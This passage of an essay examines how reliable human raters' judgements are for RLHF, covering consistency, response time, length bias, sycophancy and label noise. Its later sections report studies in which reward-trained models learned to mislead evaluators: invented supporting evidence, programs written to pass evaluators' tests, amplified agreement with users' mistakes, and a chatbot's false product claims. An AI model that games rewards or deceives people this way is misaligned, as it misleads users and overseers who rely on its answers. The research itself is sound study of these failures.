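Raters with low ratios scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm verdicts more permissive.

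The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it doesn't compare a rater's scores on repeated items. Suppose one rater gives privacy questions varied scores because she considers most of them innocent and a few dangerous, while another gives every privacy question about 90. The first gets the higher ratio, although she may be the better judge. The two groups also differ by 13 points, so dropping the more lenient half would flip borderline verdicts whatever the reason for their leniency.

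It is also unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. In simulated panels of five, majority verdicts changed for 17 requests when the panel included only low-ratio raters, and for 11 when it included only high-ratio raters. The benchmark has 150 requests, so 17 would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. Either way, the result shows that harm verdicts from small panels depend heavily on which raters are on them, but not that a fifth of the verdicts rested on no real opinion.

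### Objections to the diagnosis

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that RLHF already works well because inconsistencies average out over many raters. They reply that the inconsistencies lean towards permissiveness and so won't cancel. This reply would be strong if the ratio measured instability. But if most reversals are random, a reward model can average them out, as statistical models did for the clinicians in Goldberg's study.

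A second objection is that better statistical models of noise could solve the problem. They reply that the categories need different treatment, so a developer should discard non-attitudes but collect constructed preferences more carefully. That is sensible, but it requires a way to tell the two apart. They answer the suggestion that raters were simply not paying attention by noting that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary by topic. But passing a check shows only that someone was attentive at that moment.

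Their answer on cost is the most convincing, since repeating 5% of the items in a project with a $5,000 labelling budget would add $250. They concede that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are in large RLHF datasets, or whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

### Asking again after three days

A small October 2026 experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often people repeat their choices in the kind of comparison that RLHF uses. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

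| First verdict | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences held up better than slight ones, but a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance in samples this small. Participants could answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes were probably moves to a tie rather than reversals. In the main study, 18% of verdicts were ties. Someone answering at random with that share of ties would match an earlier preference only about 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences probably contained some signal.

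If we ignore ties, the 68% repeat rate limits how accurate a rater's labels can be. If she picks her usual favourite with probability p each time, she repeats her choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A single label would then match her usual verdict 80% of the time, or less if some pairs are clearer to her than others. Her labels also can't be right about quality more than 80% of the time, because she would then repeat her choices more than 68% of the time.

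The same 68% could also come from a rater who has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). Most of her labels would then carry no information, whereas a weak preference on every pair would make each label slightly informative. A third session wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same choice three times running on 52% of pairs. A fourth would barely help, since the predictions are 41% for the weak preference and 44% for the mixture. The distinction between a weak preference and a non-attitude, which matters so much to Ghafouri and colleagues, is therefore very hard to draw from repeated choices alone. Asking people whether they have a preference, and letting them say no, may be more useful.

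After seeing these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them. That is close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that people repeated, though a model could in principle do somewhat better by learning each person's usual choice.

Other kinds of rating vary widely in stability. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled persuasion techniques in text and later relabelled the same material. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44 on a scale that works like kappa, while agreement between different people was about 0.32. Experts agreed with their own earlier labels more than non-experts did (0.51 against 0.39). Some of the changes may be improvements, because the annotators had gained experience in between.

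Judging a second time can also increase agreement between raters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts that included many on which the first scores had differed sharply. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores. This fits Rawls's idea of considered judgement, though the annotators may have converged on a shared mistake.

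Judgements of similarity seem much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how alike two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point. Raters can see most of the similarity between two texts on the page, but to decide which is better they must weigh one quality against another. Quick judgements of text are therefore not always unstable, and a developer has to measure stability for each question on the form.

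### How raters read

Developers who can't repeat items might instead throw out labels that were given too quickly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one possible use of its new dataset, PreferRead. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. The text was blurred until readers moved the mouse over it, which recorded what they read, in what order and for how long.

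People often seemed to decide before they had finished reading. They skipped more of the answer they went on to reject, mostly near its end. In 54% of trials they went back to something they had already read, most often the answer they chose, and 74% of those who went back finished on that answer. This looks like an immediate judgement followed by a quick check, but a check that favours the chosen answer is unlikely to find strengths they missed in the other.

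People who agreed with each other reread passages more often. People who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read more slowly, taking 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. For a typical pair of answers, about 270 words in total, the difference is roughly six seconds.

The slower readers agreed less, which is the opposite of what a developer who discards quick labels would expect. De Langis and colleagues nonetheless suggest treating abnormally fast labels as suspect. Their data can't properly test this for extremely fast labels, because they had already removed trials in which people read less than 10% of the words. The differences are also small, and uncovering text with a mouse is an unnatural way to read. Agreement was low throughout, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.25. Most importantly, the study measured agreement between readers but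 didn't measure whether their labels were accurate.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found no relationship between annotators' speed and their agreement. Agreement depended instead on how far apart in time they had worked. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within the same minute, and 33 points lower when their labels were more than a day apart. A kappa of 0.98 is very high for tweets, so annotators working at the same time may also have been conferring.

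### Response time as a measure of strength

Other researchers have hoped that fast choices would reveal strong preferences, since a bare label doesn't record strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the choice was faster. On simulated raters whose response times depended on preference strength, this method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data.

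Response time was a poor measure of preference strength when tested on real raters. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and treated agreement among the four as the best available guide to how clear a preference was. Response time barely correlated with agreement (−0.05, or −0.08 when each rater's times were compared with that rater's own). It correlated more strongly with text length (0.47). Reward models trained with response times scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, about the same as the 47.7% for models trained with random numbers instead. Ordinary training scored 52.6%, and training with agreement as the measure of strength scored 55.6%.

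MultiPref's raters also had to record how strong their preference was, judge the answers on separate qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times included filling in the form as well as deciding. Kaufmann and colleagues think that a simpler form might give a clearer signal. But the times most developers log will be equally mixed.

Unlike the other studies, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgements with known right answers. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The correlation between a person's time on the task and their accuracy was below 0.04, and screens took 55 seconds on average whether people got them right or wrong. But when the researchers divided people into four groups by time and controlled for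 age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, the slower groups were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, though they also changed more figures that were already right.

The two results may differ because a few people who leave a page open can distort a simple correlation, while grouping limits their effect. Slower people did better, but when the researchers compared tables instead of people, the tables that took longer had slightly lower accuracy. This comparison excluded two tables that nearly everyone found confusing.

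### Why easy choices are fast

Evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists use to explain simple choices, predict exactly this pattern. In the best known of them, the drift-diffusion model, a person comparing two options gathers noisy evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total. She chooses A when the total reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one. Two numbers matter here. The drift, v, is how strongly the evidence favours the better option, and the threshold, a, is how much evidence she wants before deciding. With the noise fixed at a standard level:

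P(picks the better answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the rater's carefulness (2a) as β, the number that measures how closely choices follow preferences.

This example compares an easy pair (v = 1) with a hard pair (v = 0.2), and a hasty rater (a = 1) with a careful one (a = 2). The times below are in arbitrary units and exclude reading time.

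| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty rater | 88% right, time 0.76 | 60% right, time 0.99 |
| Careful rater | 98% right, time 1.93 | 69% right, time 3.80 |

Suppose a hasty rater and a careful rater each compare an easy pair of outputs and a hard pair. Each rater is faster and more accurate on the easy pair, but on either pair the careful rater is slower and more accurate, because he waits for more evidence. A developer who discards every rater's fastest labels therefore loses the labels on easy pairs, which were the most accurate. Discarding the fastest raters instead removes the hasty ones, who are less accurate.

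Raters also agree more often on easy choices. Two hasty raters would agree on the easy pair 79% of the time and on the hard pair 52% of the time, so speed and agreement would be correlated even if hurrying did not improve anyone's judgement. This could explain why the slower readers in PreferRead agreed less.

Real data from a simple task show the same link between difficulty and time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest.

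The same work separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, and recommends recording response times to help tell them apart. That may work when a rater senses that something is wrong and hesitates, but not when she notices nothing. If she misses a false claim in the middle of a fluent answer, the evidence she perceives favours the wrong answer. In the model, the drift then points towards that answer, and the hasty rater in the first column would choose in 0.76 units of time and be right only 12% of the time. Her label would be as quick as a good one, and most other raters would agree with it.

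### Separating speed from difficulty

Studies that only record how long people take can't show whether hurrying makes judgements worse, because people choose their own pace and slow down for hard items. Testing this requires assigning the pace at random. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes what seems to be the closest existing experiment, by Flanagan and colleagues (2023). Some participants had to judge within 4 seconds whether someone had broken a rule, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Those who had to wait relied more on the rule's wording.

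Time alone therefore changed the verdicts. For raters who apply rules like Sparrow's ban on financial advice, a tight quota could change which replies count as violations. But the experiment can't show which group judged better, since that depends on whether a rule should be applied by its wording or its purpose.

An experiment on RLHF labels would need pairs of answers for which experts had identified the better one without seeing any rater's verdict. Some pairs should differ in obvious ways, such as an answer that ignores the question, and others should contain a hidden flaw, such as a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph. All raters would first get enough time to read both answers. The experiment would then randomly assign each rater either a few seconds or several minutes to decide, with the same pairs judged under both limits. Some raters should judge some pairs again a week later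 under the same limit, to show whether extra time makes verdicts more consistent as well as more accurate.

If short limits lowered accuracy only on the pairs with hidden flaws, developers could keep quick labels for tone and clarity and pay for more time where errors are hard to see. If short limits didn't lower accuracy on any pairs, the time a rater took would help in judging a label only by catching people who hadn't read the text. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 300 verdicts under each limit to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, and somewhat more because each rater gives several. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for a human example, 600 verdicts would cost less than $800, plus the experts' time.

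## Whether quick judgements track quality, before and after training

A rater who gives the same verdict a week later may be repeating a mistake. To test whether quick verdicts are right, researchers need outputs whose quality they have established in some other way. Several have run such tests on ordinary outputs, and a few have also tested people on the outputs of a model after it was trained on human approval.

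### Errors that an overall score hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts, mostly written by language models, from 1 to 5 using whatever standard they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false claim or a refusal to answer. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. False claims and misreadings of the request lowered it much less, so training on such scores rewards a model more for always attempting an answer than for getting it right.

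The raters might have noticed the false claims and not minded them, but a further test suggests that their general impression also affected what they noticed. Some of the texts answered a different request from the one on the screen. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely than the others to be false, yet the second group marked them as false more often.

An assertive tone made errors harder for crowdworkers to spot. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and checked 300 examples themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Compared with ordinary answers, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, but a bias would have to differ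 between the tones to explain this pattern.

Assertive texts also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that confidence impresses raters, or that good answers tend to sound confident.

### Length and legal work

Some of the best recent evidence for quick verdicts comes from a study of lawyers. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge answers to 30 tasks from commercial practice. A language model wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. On some tasks, the lawyers chose the better of two answers. On others, they scored each answer against a rubric written by legal experts.

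Their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores and 50% for chance. Choosing took a median of 1.9 minutes and rubric scoring took 4.7. When the researchers pooled all the choices for each task, the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended ones, compared with 0.15 for the rubrics. These results are evidence against the view that a verdict needs stated reasons. But the two answers got the same marks on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, so another rubric might have done better.

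The instructions also affected length. In 99.3% of pairs, the answer meant to be better was also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of the pairs again, after replacing each weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the better one. The better answer won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time and 43.7% the second time.

To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, they assumed that being longer helps the better answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Write L for the effect of length and Q for everything else, both in percentage points:

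50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Adding the equations gives Q = 7.0, and subtracting them gives L = 13.3. If the answers were equally long, the lawyers would choose the better one about 57% of the time. Q is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

The lawyers weren't simply choosing the longer answer, because that would have given them a score of 99.3% in the first round. Length may also be reasonable to reward in legal work, where a longer answer often covers more exceptions, and some of the lengthened answers may have been better than before. But a developer who trains on these choices will reward length even when the model adds words without adding analysis.

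Length may also mislead in medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the clinical answers that won more comparisons were systematically longer and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Such comparisons can come from language models as well as people, so they are weaker evidence about human raters.

### Flattery

Agreeing with a reader's opinion makes an answer more pleasant without making it more accurate. In both experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic (flattering or unduly agreeable) responses 9% higher on average than that of others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time,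 compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

On personal and workplace conflicts, participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) preferred neutral or affirming responses to critical ones, but their ratings fell when responses became openly sycophantic. Training on such ratings should therefore favour mild agreement over open sycophancy.

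Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy and approval for four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two instructed to flatter, mildly or strongly, and one with no special instructions. On questions with known answers, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary one. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users much of the time.

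This doesn't show that participants preferred false answers to true ones. They discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, and never saw the questions that tested accuracy. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they were writing, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions.

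Tasks with a right answer give more direct evidence. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices fixing faulty machine-learning programs performed poorly with a highly sycophantic assistant, which reinforced their misconceptions. Most said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy, and a rater who doesn't notice it can't correct for it.

### The same task before and after RLHF

These experiments show which cues sway people's judgements, but not what happens when a model trains on those judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

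In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's untimed judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

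In the second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people.

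Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. All of them earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, after RLHF |
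|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in wrong approvals as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, from the first and third rows of the table. In relative terms, people approved wrong outputs about 60% more often. Their overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models became barely more accurate. In the first reading test, people's verdicts after RLHF were less accurate than random guessing.

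Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the test, made more mistakes on the model's outputs after RLHF, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. It wasn't due to less effort either. Evaluators used the full three minutes for reading answers both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds against 540).

Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented, such as statistics, was more convincing. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and better at passing the few tests that people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

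Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less. The imperfect reward therefore caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study has several limits. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The programming reward came from an automatic substitute for human judgement. Evaluators would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish a passage in three minutes, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument, and more time might have protected them from being misled. Their verdicts also weren't strictly immediate, because they could search the passage or run tests, but a rater relying on impression alone would have had even less protection.

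### How a cue loses its value

Training can stop a cue from indicating quality even if every rater starts with sensible habits. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions about a passage and gets 50 right. It quotes the passage in 40 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones.

1. A rater approves answers that contain a quotation. She is right about 80 of the 100 answers, so quotations are a good cue.
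2. The developer trains a reward model on her labels, and it learns to give higher scores to answers with quotations.
3. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score. Adding a quotation, even an invented one, is easier than working out the right answer, so quotations spread to the wrong answers too.
4. The trained model still gets 50 questions right, but it now includes quotations in 48 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones.
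5. The rater judges the new answers in the same way and is right about only 53 of them. She used to approve 20% of the wrong answers and now approves 90%.

Her likelihood ratio, which measures how much her approval should change the developer's confidence, falls from 4 (0.8/0.2) to about 1.07 (0.96/0.9). At a ratio of 1, the developer would learn nothing from her approval. A teacher who has noticed that neat handwriting tends to accompany good essays has the same problem once pupils find out that neatness earns marks.

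The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this process, but a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose the reward model scores every answer of one kind higher than every answer of another by g, and the penalty has weight λ. The model that best balances reward against penalty then has exp(g/λ) times the starting model's odds of producing the higher-scoring kind.

Suppose 62% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief over one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of about 0.5. If the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time and λ is 0.25, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, from 1:4 to 7.4:4. The trained model then agrees with the mistake 65% of the time, although the raters had only a mild preference for agreement.

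Real reward models have gaps like this on some prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Training on the same reward should make agreement less common on the other prompts, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the gaps.

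There is less evidence that RLHF increases confident wording. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. But this was only one model, and it differed from the others in many ways.

### Old records and new impressions

When a cue stops indicating quality, that is a serious problem for the view that an impression counts only if the rater has a good record. The rater in the example earned her record on the starting model's answers. She is as careful as before, and may feel as confident, but her record no longer shows how accurate she is. On Goldman's theory, her judgements of the new answers are less well justified, even if nobody has noticed the change.

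The extrapolation that Weinberg and his colleagues allowed doesn't justify using a screening test from the start of a project to judge how accurate raters are after training. Training changes the outputs in the direction that raters reward, which gives a developer reason to expect the raters to be less accurate. The developer therefore needs to test them again on outputs from the trained model after each substantial round of training.

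Developers often collect new comparisons as the model changes, which can correct a reward model trained on outdated examples but not the raters' own mistakes. In the Pong experiment, the reward model had seen only early clips, and new labels from an accurate source could have corrected it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators saw the trained model's outputs and approved more of the wrong ones than before training. New labels from them would have rewarded the misleading answers again.

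On the view that an impression is itself a reason to believe, the rater needn't know how accurate her past judgements were. But she gains an undercutting defeater if she learns that the model was trained on rewards for answers that seem right to people like her. Such a model would produce convincing answers whether or not they were true, so the fact that an answer convinces her is weaker evidence that it is true.

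The defeater doesn't affect every impression. If a rater has the impression that an answer is easy to follow, it is easy for her to follow, however the model came to write it. The defeater is also weaker if somebody tests the raters on the new outputs and finds that they are still accurate. A rater who doesn't know about the training may still be justified, as Huemer's diary-writer was, but the developer knows about it because he chose the reward.

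### Judging after the consequences

A developer could wait to collect a rating until the rater has seen the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot that could see the price and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. One version was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other was trained with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the judge learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirements before giving a rating. A language model played both the customer and the judge during training.

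The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated their satisfaction after making a decision, and again after finding out whether they had bought something suitable. The researchers also calculated each decision's utility. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

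| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, although customers of the first would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one example, the first chatbot claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer wanted when neither did. Immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with utility for the second chatbot but not for the first.

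In Liang and colleagues' explanation of the difference, a person who rates a conversation when it ends has to predict how the purchase will work out. The chatbot's claims influence that prediction, so exaggeration raises the rating. Exaggeration gains nothing if the judge sees an outcome that doesn't depend on those claims. This works even if the simulated outcome is sometimes wrong, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence it.

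The experiment is a worst case for immediate feedback, because customers couldn't check the chatbot's claims. The immediate ratings used for training also came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that people's ratings would have done the same damage.

In everyday use, people learn about outcomes more slowly. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation after it ends and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those.

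The overall fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the changes in the other four qualities were not significant. With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will be significant by luck. The interviews do show how new information changes a verdict. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague then pointed out that the employer had repealed it. Thinking longer about ChatGPT's answer wouldn't have revealed the repeal.

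### Wrong labels that standard tests miss

Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, may not reveal wrong labels in the training data. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them, then measured both pairwise accuracy and the reward margin, which is the average gap between the two answers' scores.

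Wu found that swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters required swapping 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy changed much less. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped, the smaller model still scored above 61%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, label noise can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher. If 95% of raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 95/5, or 2.94. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels lowers A's share to 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16, or about 81%, and the gap to 1.42. The gap roughly halves, but A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct. Random swaps reverse the order only if they affect more than half the labels.

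The wide gaps shrink by a larger proportion than the narrow ones. For a pair that splits raters 70–30, the same swaps lower the gap only from 0.85 to 0.56. The reward model therefore becomes worse at telling clear cases from close ones. If all the gaps shrank in proportion, the smaller margin wouldn't matter much, because the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty for straying from the starting model.

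Wu also tested how the swapped labels affected a model's output. For each of 200 prompts, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the unswapped labels scored their picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on random choice. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet that reward model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who saw only those scores would have thought the answers were getting better. The unswapped labels are an imperfect standard, though, because raters made mistakes in them too.

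Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. This is worrying because raters are least consistent on close pairs. But a rater who can't decide still picks the better answer about half the time, so ordinary indecision should do less damage than reversing every label.

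Errors that raters share are even harder to detect, because the held-out labels contain them too. If raters tend to favour confident false answers, a reward model that learns to do the same will have higher measured accuracy.

### Better raters, better tools or later feedback

Training on raters' impressions has improved models in some tasks, such as the Atari games and simulated robots used in 2017 experiments, where researchers could check the results against hidden scores. Much of what mattered in those tasks was visible on the screen, so raters judged performance more or less directly. But when the output is a written answer to a factual question, further approval from similar raters is poor evidence of improvement. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose after RLHF in every test while accuracy barely changed.

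Defenders of RLHF can reply that these failures come from poor rating conditions, which developers can improve. The reading task partly supports them. Groups of three to five people produced its answer key without time limits, so people can evidently judge such questions well if they have enough time and combine their verdicts. But removing the time limit alone wasn't enough. The reward model for the first reading test was trained on untimed judgements, and wrong approvals still rose by 24 points. The reward model may have contributed to the rise by learning the style of good arguments without learning to check them.

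Tools help if they check more than the training rewarded. The students in the programming task could run tests but wrote only a few, and the model had been trained on a reward for passing simple tests. The full test set averaged 34 tests per problem and caught errors in programs that the students had approved. Wen and colleagues suggest using language models as assistants in ways such as splitting a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising answers or debating them. But they note that, as of 2024, most research on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle and misleading errors, which are the ones raters need help to find.

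Later feedback works best when the outcome arrives soon and is easy to connect with the answer, as when a customer opens a box and finds the wrong television. If a user asks whether to leave a steady job, a simulation would have to replace years of experience, so the label would record a reaction to a language model's forecast. That forecast could still be more useful than the rater's own, particularly if the answer being judged can't influence it, but someone would have to compare such forecasts with what happened to real people.
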